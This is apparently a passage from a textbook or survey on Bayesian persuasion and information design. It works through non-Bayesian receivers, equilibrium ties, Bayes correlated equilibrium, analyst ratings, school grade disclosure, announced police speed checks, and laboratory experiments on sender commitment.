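Suppose the judge gives the prior odds only a square-root weight, so that α is 1/2 and β is 1. The correct prior odds of guilt are 0.3/0.7 = 0.429, but she starts from √0.429 = 0.655. If the investigation accuses every guilty defendant and a share x of innocent ones, a "guilty" report multiplies the odds by 1/x. She convicts if 0.655/x is at least 1, so the prosecutor can raise x from 3/7 to 0.655. His conviction rate rises from 60 per cent to

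0.3 + 0.7 × 0.655 = 0.758,

or about 76 per cent.

The envelope gives the same answer. The judge convicts when the correct posterior is at least 0.396, because her distortion turns a posterior of 0.396 into 0.5. The prosecutor's payoff graph jumps to 1 at 0.396 instead of 0.5, so the envelope's height at the prior is 0.3/0.396 = 0.758. About 40 per cent of the people the judge convicts are guilty, although she believes that half are.

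A prosecutor facing this judge still needs only two reports. De Clippel and Zhang find that recommendations are generally enough if D maps straight lines to straight lines, so that a belief between two others stays between them after the distortion. With three or more states, Grether's rule has this property only if β is 1. Otherwise the sender may need more messages than there are responses, though with errors of this kind it never needs more than there are states.

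### Who gains from the errors

A receiver who understands a message correctly cannot lose on average by hearing it, but the square-root judge does. She would reach 70 correct verdicts out of 100 by acquitting everyone, and she reaches only 54 by listening to the prosecutor. A conservative judge can do better than a perfect Bayesian:

| Judge | Innocent defendants accused under the best investigation | Convictions | Correct verdicts |
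|---|---|---|---|
| Updates correctly | 43% | 60% | 70% |
| Gives the prior odds a square-root weight | 65% | 76% | 54% |
| Moves four-fifths of the way to the correct posterior | 35% | 55% | 75% |
| Moves halfway | 18% | 43% | 87% |
| Moves a quarter of the way | No investigation works | 0% | 70% |

The judge who moves halfway convicts only when the correct probability of guilt is at least 0.7, because her own belief is then (0.3 + 0.7)/2 = 0.5. The prosecutor has to give her better evidence than he would give a judge who updated correctly, and the better evidence more than makes up for her mistake. But if a judge moves only a quarter of the way, her belief reaches only 0.475 even after conclusive proof, so she acquits everyone. De Clippel and Zhang find a similar pattern for a shopper whose updating is biased against a product. Up to a point, more bias makes her better off on average, because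 the firm has to limit its recommendations to cases where the product suits her well.

The prosecutor, like any sender whose payoff depends only on the response, would always prefer a less conservative judge, but a sender whose preferences depend on the state may not. In one of de Clippel and Zhang's examples, an employee called Abe gathers information for a manager, who can assign a new project to him or his colleague Bob, or drop it. The project is equally likely to be good or bad. Abe gains 1 if he gets a good project and loses 2 if he gets a bad one, so he wants the manager to avoid bad projects. But if the manager is more than 80 per cent sure that the project is good, she will choose Bob.

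With a Bayesian manager, Abe's best strategy leaves her either certain that the project is bad or exactly 80 per cent sure that it is good, and his average payoff is 0.25. A conservative manager who moves her belief only nine-tenths of the way to the correct probability is 80 per cent sure when she should be 83 per cent sure. Abe can therefore screen out more bad projects without losing the good ones to Bob, which raises his average payoff to 0.3.

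De Clippel and Zhang prove that this reversal is general. Suppose two different updating rules each have an invertible distortion function, meaning that different correct posteriors always lead to different beliefs. Then neither rule is better for the sender in every persuasion problem. This holds even if one of the rules is Bayesian updating, so a sender must know the payoffs to tell whether it would prefer a more rational receiver.

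Correlation neglect, which has no distortion function, never hurts the sender, because the sender can always put its evidence into a single message that the receiver interprets correctly. The sender can also do much better by repeating itself. If the prosecutor gives the judge two copies of the same report and she treats them as independent, a "guilty" result multiplies the odds of guilt by 1/x². He can then convict 76 per cent of defendants, the same as with the square-root judge. Ten copies would raise this to 94 per cent. De Clippel and Zhang cite work by Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin showing that a sender can get close to its ideal payoff this way.

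Splitting a message into steps does not change what a sender can achieve with a Bayesian receiver, but it can matter when the receiver makes errors. *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) shows that releasing information in sequence can work better against a conservative receiver. Suppose the judge who moves only a quarter of the way starts each update from her current belief. One conclusive proof of guilt takes her from 0.3 to 0.475, and a second takes her to 0.61, so she convicts. *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (2025) analyses two-step persuasion for other kinds of error. Two steps can also help the sender when the receiver neglects base rates. If the square-root judge first receives an uninformative report, her odds still rise from 0.429 to 0.655. When she updates again, she takes the square root of 0.655, and the prosecutor can convict 87 per cent of defendants.

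All of these strategies require the sender to know which error the receiver makes. A prosecutor who knew only that the judge's belief might be off by up to 0.05 could protect himself by choosing an investigation that makes the correct posterior 0.55 after a "guilty" report. He would then win 55 per cent of cases whatever her error in that range. With the textbook investigation he could win 60 per cent, but she would acquit everyone if her belief leaned even slightly towards innocence.

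## Predicting behaviour from the strategy

An observer who knows the prior, the payoffs and the strategy can work out the posterior after each message and the receiver's best response to it. The probability of a response is the total probability of the messages that lead to it. If the investigation accuses 2/7 of innocent defendants, for example, the judge convicts 50 per cent of all defendants. The textbook investigation accuses 3/7 of innocent defendants, which leaves the judge indifferent between convicting and acquitting after a "guilty" report. Any conviction rate from 0 to 60 per cent is then consistent with her payoffs, even if she knows the strategy and updates perfectly.

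### Ties at the sender's optimum

The observer can predict more if the prosecutor chose the investigation himself. Suppose the judge convicted only nine times in ten when she was indifferent. The prosecutor would then win 54 per cent of cases with the 3/7 investigation. He could win almost 60 per cent by accusing slightly fewer innocent defendants, because the judge would then strictly prefer to convict. But he could always do slightly better by moving closer to 3/7, so he would have no best choice. An equilibrium exists only if the judge always convicts when indifferent, and the conviction rate is then 60 per cent.

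*Perfect Bayesian Persuasion* compares this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other accepts or refuses. In the unique subgame-perfect equilibrium, the second player accepts an offer of nothing, because otherwise the first player would have no best offer.

Without an assumption about how the receiver breaks ties, the sender's possible equilibrium payoffs form an interval. Its maximum is the height of the usual concave envelope, and its minimum is the most the sender could guarantee itself if the receiver broke every tie against it. With finitely many states or responses, the two are equal if every response that is ever best for the receiver is her only best response at some belief. The sender can then move each posterior slightly towards a belief at which the receiver strictly prefers the response the sender wants, which barely lowers the sender's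 payoff. Lipnowski and colleagues show that, with finitely many states and responses, almost all receiver payoffs meet this condition. Combined with earlier work by Li and Norman, their result implies that the probability of each response in each state is also generically unique.

In one exception, the judge can acquit, impose life imprisonment or impose the death penalty, and she considers the two sentences equally just. The prosecutor gets 1 from life imprisonment, 0 from an acquittal and −1 from a death sentence. The prior probability of guilt is 0.25, so he can make her posterior 0 half the time and 0.5 the other half, when the report is "guilty". This earns him 0.5 on average if she responds to a "guilty" report with life imprisonment, and −0.5 if she responds with death. More evidence of guilt would not make her prefer one sentence to the other. His equilibrium payoff can be anything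 from 0, which he can get by revealing nothing, to 0.5.

The problem can arise even if no two responses are equivalent. Suppose an auditor can open a file at no cost and benefits from opening it only if there is fraud, which has probability 1/2. The sender loses 1 if the auditor opens it. If she is certain there is no fraud, she is indifferent between opening the file and leaving it closed, but any doubt makes her open it. The sender's equilibrium payoff can therefore be anything from −1 to −0.5.

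### When the strategy is unknown

An observer who doesn't know what the receiver has been told can still rule out some behaviour. Let x(r | θ) be the probability of response r in state θ, and let u(r, θ) be the receiver's payoff. The obedience constraints require that, for every response r and every alternative r′,

Σ p(θ) x(r | θ) [u(r, θ) − u(r′, θ)] ≥ 0,

where the sum runs over the states. Dividing the left-hand side by the overall probability of r gives the receiver's expected gain from choosing r instead of r′ if all she knows is that r was recommended.

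These constraints are linear in x, as are the requirements that the probabilities be non-negative and sum to 1 in each state. An observer who wants to know the possible range of some average, such as the conviction rate, can therefore solve two linear programmes, which maximise and minimise

Σ p(θ) x(r | θ) v(r, θ)

over all states and responses. Here v can be any quantity that depends on the response and the state.

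In the prosecutor's case, let g be the probability that the judge convicts a guilty defendant and i the probability that she convicts an innocent one. The obedience constraints are

0.3g ≥ 0.7i for convictions, and

0.7(1 − i) ≥ 0.3(1 − g) for acquittals.

The constraint on acquittals always holds when the one on convictions does. The conviction rate is 0.3g + 0.7i, which is at most 0.6g, so it cannot exceed 60 per cent. It can be as low as zero, because the judge acquits everyone if she learns nothing.

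That range is wide, but the same constraints imply that she reaches the correct verdict in at least 70 per cent of cases, whatever she has been told. An observer who learns that she convicts half of all defendants can conclude that she convicts at least five-sixths of the guilty and between 29 and 36 per cent of the innocent.

The constraints assume that the judge updates correctly. The judge who gives the prior odds only a square-root weight can convict 76 per cent of defendants, which is outside the range. An observer who saw this rate would know that some assumption was wrong, but not which one, because a judge who updated correctly but was willing to convict on weaker evidence could produce the same rate.

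### Bayes correlated equilibrium

In *Bayes correlated equilibrium and the comparison of information structures in games*, Bergemann and Morris (2016) extend this method to games with many players. They separate the basic game (the players' options, their payoffs and the prior) from the players' information. A *Bayes correlated equilibrium* is a rule that recommends an option to each player in each state, such that every player wants to follow their recommendation given what it implies about the state and about the other players' recommendations.

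Bergemann and Morris show that these rules describe exactly the outcomes that could arise in equilibrium if the players may have information the observer doesn't know about. For a single receiver, this follows from the earlier argument that recommendations are enough, since a sender could use any rule that meets the obedience constraints as its strategy.

If we know that the players already have some information, we can rule out more outcomes. Suppose the judge has her own evidence, which points the right way 80 per cent of the time, whether or not the defendant is guilty. If 30 of 100 defendants are guilty, her evidence points to guilt for 24 guilty and 14 innocent defendants, and to innocence for 6 guilty and 56 innocent ones. Extra information could persuade her to acquit at most 28 of the 38 who look guilty, because at least half of those she acquits must be innocent. Similarly, it could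 persuade her to convict at most 12 of the 62 who look innocent. She must therefore convict between 10 and 50 per cent of all defendants.

| What the observer knows besides the prior and payoffs | Possible conviction rate |
|---|---|
| The investigation accuses all guilty defendants and 2/7 of innocent ones | 50% |
| A third party imposed an investigation that accuses all guilty defendants and 3/7 of innocent ones | 0–60% |
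| The prosecutor could commit to any investigation before knowing the state | 60% |
| The prosecutor could not commit, and the judge has no other information | 0% |
| Nothing about the judge's information | 0–60% |
| The judge has her own evidence, which is right 80% of the time, and may have more | 10–50% |

In their later survey, Bergemann and Morris distinguish literal information design, in which someone actually chooses what the players learn, from metaphorical information design, in which an observer imagines such a person to find the limits of what could happen. For example, an economist might want to know how volatile output could be, given the shocks that firms face. The economist can imagine a designer who chooses the firms' information to maximize that volatility, although nobody in the economy wants this.

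### When the degree of commitment is unknown

An observer may know which actions a sender can take but not whether the sender is committed to a strategy. Boleslavsky and Shadmehr consider a signalling game in which a committed strategy produces the action with some probability, and otherwise the sender chooses freely after learning the state. The players know this probability and the committed strategy. The observer knows neither, but can still find every payoff the sender might get in equilibrium. These are the payoffs at the prior in the join of the actions' payoff graphs, which contains every weighted average that uses at most one point from each graph.

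The receiver cannot tell whether the sender chose an action freely, so each action leads to a single posterior, and these posteriors average to the prior. The sender's payoff must therefore be in the join. Conversely, for every point in the join, there is a strategy that produces it, and a sender certain to be bound by that strategy would get that payoff.

Boleslavsky and Shadmehr assume that the receiver has only one best response to each action at each posterior. If she were indifferent between responses, she might choose one that gave the sender less than the graph shows. To allow for this, an observer would have to add the payoffs from her other best responses to the graphs.

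Spence's labour market meets the assumption if the employer always pays a worker's expected productivity. In the earlier example, where the average wage is always 1.4, suppose workers can get either no education or one unit. An observer who knew that workers could not commit would predict an average payoff of 1.2 if workers separate, or 1.4 if nobody gets education. Without knowing whether they could commit, the observer can say only that the average payoff is between 0.6 and 1.4. It is 0.6 if a rule makes every worker get one unit, which costs them 0.8 on average.

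### Ratings that some investors take literally

Boleslavsky and Shadmehr also use the join to predict how a financial analyst would rate an asset that is worth 1 if good and 0 if bad. The analyst commits to a rating policy and wants people to invest. Sophisticated investors know the policy and update correctly, while naive investors buy whenever the rating is high. Each investor has an alternative investment worth between 0 and 1. Giving a bad asset a high rating costs the analyst k, for example through the risk of legal action.

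Let ν be the share of investors who are naive and F(q) the share of sophisticated investors who buy at a posterior of q. The analyst's payoff is

(1 − ν)F(q) + ν − k(1 − q) after a high rating, and

(1 − ν)F(q) after a low rating.

Suppose a fifth of assets are good, a fifth of investors are naive, k is 0.1 and F(q) = q², so most investors have good alternatives. The analyst earns an average payoff of 0.2 from honest ratings and about 0.15 from always giving a high rating. The analyst earns the most, 0.24, by giving bad assets a high rating and good assets a low one. Sophisticated investors then buy the good assets, while naive investors buy the bad ones. The analyst prefers this to honesty because bad assets are four times as common as good ones, so naive investors buy more often.

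Without commitment, the analyst would always give a high rating in this example, and sophisticated investors would ignore it. Boleslavsky and Shadmehr show that, under the D1 criterion, a high rating is never bad news in the model without commitment. So if sophisticated investors treat high ratings as a reason to sell, that suggests the analyst has commitment.

Some observed trading fits this prediction. Boleslavsky and Shadmehr cite a 2007 study by De Franco, Lu and Vasvari, who used data from the Global Research Analyst Settlement, a case that US regulators brought over investment banks' research. Analysts had often been more positive in public than in private, and institutions sold the highly rated assets while individuals bought them. But the institutions might have learned about the assets from other sources and sold despite the high ratings. The evidence for inverted ratings would be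 stronger if good assets had also received low ratings and institutions had bought them.

The theory also predicts how ratings change with the share of naive investors. Suppose half of assets are good, k is 0.5 and F(q) = 2q − q², so most investors have poor alternatives. If 10 per cent of investors are naive, a committed analyst always gives a low rating, because high ratings would attract too few naive investors to justify the cost of overrating bad assets. If 25 per cent are naive, the analyst gives a high rating to two-thirds of good assets and one-third of bad ones, so sophisticated investors learn something from the rating. If 40 per cent are naive, the analyst always gives a high rating. A larger share of naive investors can therefore make ratings more informative, whereas without commitment it can only make them less informative.

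Regulators restrict analysts' private communication with sophisticated investors to protect everyone else. In the example with inverted ratings, lifting the restriction would help naive investors, because the analyst could tell sophisticated investors the truth in private and give every asset a high rating. Naive investors would then buy the good assets as well as the bad ones.

### How much schools reveal about their students

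An analyst with no competitors needs to consider only how investors will respond, but a school that hides its students' marks also has to consider what other schools reveal, because their students want the same jobs. Ostrovsky and Schwarz (2010), in *Information Disclosure and Unraveling in Matching Markets*, study many small schools that each want to place their students in the best possible jobs on average. Employers know how ability is distributed among each school's students and how the school writes transcripts. They rank students by expected ability, and the highest-ranked students get the best jobs. The number of jobs of each quality is fixed.

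Suppose jobs range evenly in quality from 0 to 100. Half of the schools are strong, with abilities spread evenly from 0 to 100, and half are weak, with abilities spread evenly from 0 to 50. If every school reveals each student's ability, the average student from a strong school gets a job of quality 62.5. One strong school could do better by giving all its students the same transcript. Employers would expect each of them to have an ability of 50, which is higher than three-quarters of all students have, so they would all get jobs of quality 75.

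It is not an equilibrium for all the strong schools to do this, either. One school could single out a few of its weakest students, which would raise employers' expectations of the rest to just above 50. Those students would then rank above everyone else and get the best jobs.

In equilibrium, the strong schools hide some of the differences between their students, and no student has an expected ability above 75. Job quality then rises linearly with expected ability, so no school can gain by revealing more or less. The average placement is 66.7 at strong schools and 33.3 at weak ones. Weak schools would average 37.5 if every school were honest.

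Ostrovsky and Schwarz prove that, under mild conditions, schools reveal the same total amount of information in every equilibrium. That amount depends on the overall distributions of ability and job quality, but not on how students are divided among schools. The result assumes that schools can commit to their policies. Without commitment, the same disclosure would still be an equilibrium, but one of many.

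The model also predicts when employers will hire students early. If schools in the example revealed everything, an employer with a job of quality 70 could expect a student of ability 46.7 by waiting for final grades, but 50 by hiring a strong school's student before any grades were available. The student would also gain, since waiting would lead to a job of quality 62.5 on average. If schools revealed the equilibrium amount of information, waiting would lead the student to a job of quality 66.7 on average, and any employer with a better job than that could get a better student by waiting. Early hiring can therefore be a sign that schools reveal too much for the market to be stable.

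Ostrovsky and Schwarz describe several practices that fit these predictions. For nearly 40 years, business students at Stanford had followed a norm of not showing employers their grades. Almost 40 per cent of high schools, and over 90 per cent of private schools without a religious affiliation, did not tell colleges how their pupils ranked. When recruiters asked a placement director at Northwestern University for his three best candidates, he insisted on naming six. Judges interviewed law students for clerkships at the start of the students' second year, when only a third of their grades were available.

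These examples show that schools hide information and that employers sometimes hire early, but they do not test the theory's prediction of how much information schools hide. Ostrovsky and Schwarz would need to measure the distributions of ability and job quality to test that, and they do not. The practices also have other possible explanations. At Stanford, the norm was the students' own, whereas in the model the school decides. Grade inflation can make transcripts less informative without anyone intending it. Ostrovsky and Schwarz note that employers may also hire early because they have market power or because the matching system is unstable.

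### Announced speed checks

Police sometimes announce where they will check for speeding, which seems to tell drivers where they can speed safely. Criminologists have explained such crackdowns as a bluff that makes people overestimate the risk of being caught at other times. Eeckhout, Persico and Todd's *A Theory of Optimal Random Crackdowns* (2010) shows that crackdowns can work even if everybody knows the true risk.

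Suppose 50 people in a group of 100 never commit a crime, and the other 50 do so unless they are certain to be caught. The police can check 50 people. If the police choose whom to check at random, 50 people commit a crime. If half of each type has brown eyes and the police announce that they will check everyone with brown eyes, only 25 people commit a crime.

The calculation resembles Bayesian persuasion. The announcement raises some people's probability of being checked and lowers others', but police resources fix the average. To find the lowest average crime rate they can achieve, the police plot the crime rate against this probability and take the highest convex curve that lies on or below the graph. This curve is the concave envelope turned upside down. If it is straight around the average probability, the police should divide people into two groups, with probabilities at the two ends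 of the straight section. If the police get more resources, they should move people into the group with more checks and leave both groups' probabilities unchanged.

Eeckhout and colleagues compared these predictions with police records from the Belgian province of Eastern Flanders for 2000 to 2003, which cover 6.5 million cars. The police announced that they would check a section of motorway during a six-hour period, but not exactly where, when or in which direction. They also made unannounced checks. They could issue only a limited number of tickets each year, and the theory makes the same predictions under this limit as under a limit on checks.

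| Prediction | Observed behaviour |
|---|---|
| The police use at most two probabilities of checking | On the A14 in 2000, the average probability was 26% with an announcement, 1.1% on days with no announcements, and 0.3% when the announcement was for another road |
| A larger ticket budget leads to more announcements but the same probabilities | Tickets rose from 33,951 in 2000 to 78,136 in 2002, and the share of time slots with announced checks rose from 1.2% to 6.2%. On the A14, the probability was 24% with an announcement in 2002 and 2.4% on days with none |
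| The police issue more tickets per car during announced periods | On the A10, they issued tickets to an expected 0.5% of cars in announced periods and 0.03% at other times |

The large gap between announced and unannounced periods supports the theory. The strict prediction of at most two probabilities fails, because a statistical test rejects that the two lower probabilities are equal. Eeckhout and colleagues consider the probabilities roughly stable as the budget grew, although the small probability of an unannounced check on the A14 about doubled. They also call the test based on tickets weak, because it could have failed only if announcements had made drivers about ten times less likely to speed.

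After accounting for traffic, time of year and other conditions, Eeckhout and colleagues estimate that announcements reduced the share of drivers speeding by 5 to 15.5 per cent on the A10 and by 8 to 9.6 per cent on the A14. The estimated reduction on a third road, the R4, was smaller and not statistically distinguishable from zero. Because the police scheduled announcements at least a month ahead and rotated them fairly mechanically, these differences probably reflect the announcements rather than unusual conditions on the days the police chose.

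The records cannot show whether announced checks prevented more speeding than the same number of tickets spread evenly would have. That depends on how many people would speed at probabilities between the two levels the police used. The theory predicts that the police will avoid those probabilities, so the data contain almost no information about them.

The theory also assumes that drivers cannot easily avoid the checks. This is plausible in Flanders, where the alternative was a slow country road, but may be less so elsewhere. *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources* reports a randomised experiment in Rajasthan, India, in which police either kept drink-driving checkpoints at the best location or rotated them among three locations. Rotating checkpoints reduced night-time accidents by 17 per cent and night-time deaths by 25 per cent, while fixed ones had no significant effect. Drivers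 learned where the checkpoints were and changed their behaviour strategically. In Eeckhout and colleagues' model, always concentrating checks on the same stretch of road works as well as rotating them, but rotation may be essential if drivers can take another route.

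## Experiments on commitment and inference

Police records and trading data rarely reveal what receivers knew about the sender's strategy. In a laboratory, an experimenter can choose the prior and the payoffs, show the receiver the strategy, and decide how firmly it binds the sender.

### Three balls in an urn

Fréchette and colleagues built their experiment around a guessing game. A computer draws one ball from an urn that holds two blue balls and one red. The receiver earns $2 for guessing the colour correctly, and the sender earns $2 whenever the receiver guesses red. The prior probability of red is 1/3, so a receiver who learns nothing should guess blue. A fully committed sender does best to send a red message whenever the ball is red and half the time when it is blue. The posterior probability of red after a red message is then 1/2, and the sender wins two-thirds of the time if receivers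 guess red after that message.

Each round had up to three stages:

1. The sender used sliders on a screen to set the probability of a red, blue or blank message for each colour of ball. The receiver could see this announced strategy.
2. The sender learned the colour and could privately change the probabilities for it.
3. The receiver chose a guess for each possible message. The message came from the announced strategy with probability χ and otherwise from the revised one.

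Both players knew χ, the sender's credibility, which was 0.2, 0.8 or 1. When χ was 1, there was no second stage. In half the treatments, the sender could send any message about any ball. In the others, messages were verifiable. The software blocked a red message about a blue ball and a blue message about a red one, but always allowed a blank message.

The 384 participants were undergraduates at New York University, and each took part in one of the six treatments. They kept the same role for 25 paid rounds and played with a randomly chosen partner in each. Fréchette and colleagues analyse the last ten rounds, after participants had had time to learn the game.

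The theory predicts that commitment makes unverifiable messages more informative and verifiable messages less informative. Without commitment, unverifiable messages would convey nothing, as in the prosecutor's case, while verifiable messages would reveal the ball's color, because a sender with a red ball would prove it and a blank message would therefore mean blue. A committed sender who can only send verifiable messages would stay silent about every red ball and half of the blue ones. A receiver who gets a blank message would then assign probability 1/2 to red, as would one who gets a red message under the other rule. With full commitment, the choice of rule should therefore make no difference.

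Partial commitment can sustain this silence only if χ is at least 2/3. A sender who can revise will prove that a red ball is red and say nothing about a blue one, so when χ is low, most blank messages come from blue balls.

### Predicted and observed informativeness

Fréchette and colleagues measure how much senders revealed by calculating the correlation between the ball's colour and the guesses of an ideal receiver, who updates correctly and allows for the way senders revise. Real receivers' mistakes therefore don't affect the measure. The correlation is 1 if the ideal receiver always guesses correctly and 0 if the guesses are unrelated to the colour. The best strategy with full commitment gives a correlation of 0.5.

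| Messages | | χ = 0.2 | χ = 0.8 | χ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unverifiable | Predicted | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| | Observed | 0.00 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Verifiable | Predicted | 1 | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| | Observed | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.77 |

Commitment made unverifiable messages more informative and verifiable ones less informative, as the theory predicts. A general taste for honesty or general confusion would not easily explain these opposite effects. But informativeness under verifiable messages fell by only about a quarter of the predicted amount. The theory predicts most of that fall between χ = 0.2 and χ = 0.8, where the observed change was too small to be statistically significant.

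The largest failure is at full commitment, where both figures should be 0.5. Verifiable messages scored 0.77 and unverifiable ones 0.34.

The shortfall for unverifiable messages depends partly on the measure. A strategy that raises the posterior to 0.49 scores zero, because the ideal receiver still guesses blue, while one that raises it to 0.5 can score 0.5. Fréchette and colleagues also compare the average posterior probability of red when the ball is red with the average when it is blue. With full commitment and unverifiable messages, these averages were 0.53 and 0.23, a difference of 0.30, slightly above the predicted 0.25. Senders were therefore not especially secretive on average, but many revealed too little to change the ideal receiver's guess. With verifiable messages the difference was 0.69, again compared with a predicted 0.25, so the gap between verifiable and unverifiable messages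 appears on both measures.

### What people understood about commitment

The treatments with χ = 0.8 allow a direct test, because the same sender acts both with and without commitment. When messages were unverifiable, informativeness fell from 0.43 in the announced strategies to 0.02 in the revised ones. Senders who had announced that they would sometimes report a blue ball as blue mostly claimed red once they saw one. When messages were verifiable, informativeness rose from 0.83 to 0.99, because senders who had planned to stay silent about a red ball now proved that it was red.

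Receivers anticipated that senders might revise their announced strategies, and paid much less attention to an announcement that probably didn't bind the sender. Suppose a receiver calculates the posterior probability of red from the announced strategy alone, ignoring possible revisions. With full commitment and unverifiable messages, receivers were 40 percentage points more likely to guess red after a red message when this posterior was above 1/2 than when it was below. At χ = 0.2, the difference was only 6 points. For blank messages under the verifiable rule, the corresponding differences were 56 and 14 points.

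### Commitment blindness

The averages combine senders who behaved very differently. Fréchette and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to sort the strategies in the χ = 0.8 treatments into four groups for each rule. A typical sender stayed in the same group more than 80 per cent of the time.

| Group | Share, unverifiable | Informativeness | Share, verifiable | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
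| Close to the predicted strategy | 46% | 0.51 | 23% | 0.57 |
| Commitment-blind | 30% | 0.01 | 33% | 0.94 |
| Mildly averse to lying | 9% | 0.64 | 22% | 0.93 |
| Responds to commitment but conceals too little | – | – | 22% | 0.89 |
| No clear pattern | 15% | 0.20 | – | – |

A sender has what Fréchette and colleagues call *commitment blindness* if they choose the announced strategy as though it did not bind them. When messages are unverifiable, such a sender reveals too little. They announce a red message for every ball, so the receiver can see that the message carries no information and guesses blue. When messages are verifiable, the same mistake makes the sender reveal too much. They announce a red message for red balls and a blank for blue ones, which gives the colour away.

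Commitment blindness explains the gap between observed and predicted informativeness better when messages are unverifiable than when they are verifiable. If the commitment-blind senders had behaved like the group closest to the prediction, average informativeness at χ = 0.8 would have been about 0.48 with unverifiable messages, close to the predicted 0.50. With verifiable messages it would have been 0.72, still well above the predicted 0.57, because two other groups also revealed nearly everything.

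Two other common explanations, aversion to lying and generosity towards receivers, don't explain the gap well. Aversion to lying would make unverifiable messages more informative than predicted, but they were less informative. Generosity doesn't fit because a sender who announces a useless strategy earns almost nothing and could help both sides by revealing more.

Receivers may be responsible for part of the gap in informativeness between verifiable and unverifiable messages. Given how receivers guessed, a fully committed sender would have earned the most with an informativeness of 0.60 when messages were unverifiable and 0.75 when they were verifiable. Fréchette and colleagues point out that this difference is only 35 per cent of the observed gap, and that senders with unverifiable messages revealed less than the theory predicts when they should have revealed more. With verifiable messages,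 0.75 is close to the 0.77 that senders averaged. Cautious receivers may therefore explain much of the excess informativeness with verifiable messages, unless the match is a coincidence produced by averaging very open senders with more secretive ones.

Fréchette and colleagues also fit a *quantal response* model, in which people usually, but not always, choose better options over worse ones. It reproduces 70 to 80 per cent of the gap at full commitment. This is weaker support for commitment blindness than it sounds, because the model starts from the groups of strategies that senders used in each treatment, which already contain much of the difference it is meant to reproduce.

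The experiment cannot show why some senders are commitment-blind. They might misunderstand what it means for a strategy to bind them, or expect receivers to believe any red message. They might also work out what they would do after seeing the ball and announce that as their strategy. Choosing a full strategy is harder than choosing one message, so that difficulty could contribute too.

*Supplement to “Rules and Commitment in Communication”* (Fréchette, Lizzeri and Perego, 2022) reports two extra treatments that bear on complexity, both with full commitment and unverifiable messages. Removing the blank message, which senders don't need under that rule, raised informativeness from 0.34 to 0.41, so a simpler task reduced the shortfall but did not remove it. The other treatment, with 72 participants, left the task as it was but paid receivers only 67 cents for correctly guessing red. In theory,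 receivers should then guess red only at a posterior of 3/4 or more, and senders should label five-sixths of blue balls correctly instead of half. The difference between the average posteriors for red and blue balls rose from 0.30 to 0.42, while the theory predicts a rise from 0.25 to 0.63.

### How receivers responded to each posterior

Receivers' behavior is clearest in the treatment without blank messages, which had 70 participants. A receiver who updated correctly would always guess red when the posterior was above 1/2 and never when it was below.

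| Correct posterior | Guessed red after a red message | Guessed red after a blue message | Guessed red after either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 or above | 62% | 38% | 57% |
| Below 1/2 | 21% | 5% | 11% |

Receivers responded to the evidence, but also to the colour of the message, which should not matter once they account for the strategy. Some guessed blue even when the strategy made it almost certain that the ball was red.

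Individual receivers were more consistent than one would expect from these averages. Fréchette and colleagues found the threshold that best fit each person's guesses, with red guessed at any posterior above it and blue at any below. For 46 per cent of receivers, a threshold fit every guess, and for 89 per cent it fit more than four-fifths of them. The thresholds varied widely. A quarter of receivers were within 5 percentage points of the threshold that a perfect Bayesian would have shown on the same data, and a third were within 10. Of the rest, some demanded too much evidence and others too little.

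Because receivers' thresholds vary, the sender's payoff rises gradually as a little more honesty persuades a few more receivers. If every receiver switched at exactly 1/2, the payoff would jump there, and labelling half of the blue balls correctly would be best. With varied thresholds, the best informativeness is 0.60, which corresponds to labelling about 63 per cent of blue balls correctly and brings the posterior after a red message to 0.57. Senders still earned more by revealing part of the truth than by revealing all of it, consistent with the central idea of Bayesian persuasion, and they earned more by revealing everything than by revealing nothing.

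### Cards and envelopes

*Bayesian Persuasion: Evidence from the Laboratory* (Nguyen, 2017) makes choosing a strategy less abstract by replacing sliders and probabilities with cards and envelopes. The sender puts each of two red cards and three blue cards in a red or a blue envelope, and the computer picks one of the five envelopes at random. The receiver sees how the sender filled the envelopes and the colour of the chosen one, then guesses the colour of the card inside. The receiver gets a point for a correct guess, and the sender gets a point if the guess is red.

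The number of cards limits how finely a sender can adjust the posterior. Putting both red cards and two blue ones in red envelopes makes the posterior probability of red 1/2, and removing one blue card raises it to 2/3, the next possible value. Lu (2017), in *Discussion of “Bayesian Persuasion: Evidence from the Laboratory”*, reports that receivers guessed red about 60 per cent of the time when the colours were equally likely. The figures in the table are based on that rate and on the assumption that receivers otherwise guess the more likely colour.

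| Cards in red envelopes | Posterior after a red envelope | How often the sender wins |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 0.4 | 0% |
| Two red, two blue | 0.5 | 48% |
| Two red, one blue | 0.67 | 60% |
| Two red | 1 | 40% |

If receivers always guessed red at even odds, a sender who put two blue cards in red envelopes would win 80 per cent of the time. If they did so less than 75 per cent of the time, the safer strategy of putting only one blue card in a red envelope would be better, so Nguyen treats the safer strategy as optimal.

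In the pilot, senders chose among six kinds of strategy over 16 paid rounds, apparently at random. For the main experiment, with 84 University of Arizona students, Nguyen cut the options to four, extended play to 80 paid rounds, and showed senders the average past payoff of each strategy. According to Lu, senders chose the best strategy about a third of the time at first and nearly two-thirds of the time in rounds 60 to 80. About half of the senders settled on the best strategy, a quarter settled on another, and a quarter never settled. Receivers made the predicted guess in 91 per cent of rounds.

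These senders did better than the ones with sliders, but they also had more help. They could see which of four options had paid best, so they didn't need to understand why a noisy strategy persuades receivers. Lu wondered whether some senders who settled on a worse option had tried the best one and been unlucky, and suggested testing whether senders would behave differently against automated receivers. Fréchette and colleagues kept human receivers because they wanted to study, among other things, senders' beliefs about how other people interpret messages.

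Au and Li (2018) simplified the receiver's task instead. According to the 2019 version of Fréchette and colleagues' paper, senders in this experiment chose the posteriors directly, so receivers didn't have to use Bayes' rule. The same pairs played together for ten rounds, and two treatments used different priors. Au and Li also added a concern for reciprocity to the theory. As in the other two experiments, senders on average revealed only part of their information, and receivers became more willing to go against their prior as the posterior rose.

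### Compliance at even odds

In all three experiments, receivers with a posterior of 1/2 often did not do what the sender wanted, although in the equilibrium of the standard model they always do. Fréchette and colleagues put the rate at which they did so at around 50 per cent in both Nguyen's experiment and Au and Li's, somewhat below Lu's figure for Nguyen's experiment.

Indifference is enough to explain the behaviour at exactly 1/2. The theory requires full compliance at a tie only when the sender could otherwise raise the posterior by a tiny amount. In Nguyen's game, the sender's next available posterior was 2/3, so the theory allows any rate of compliance at 1/2.

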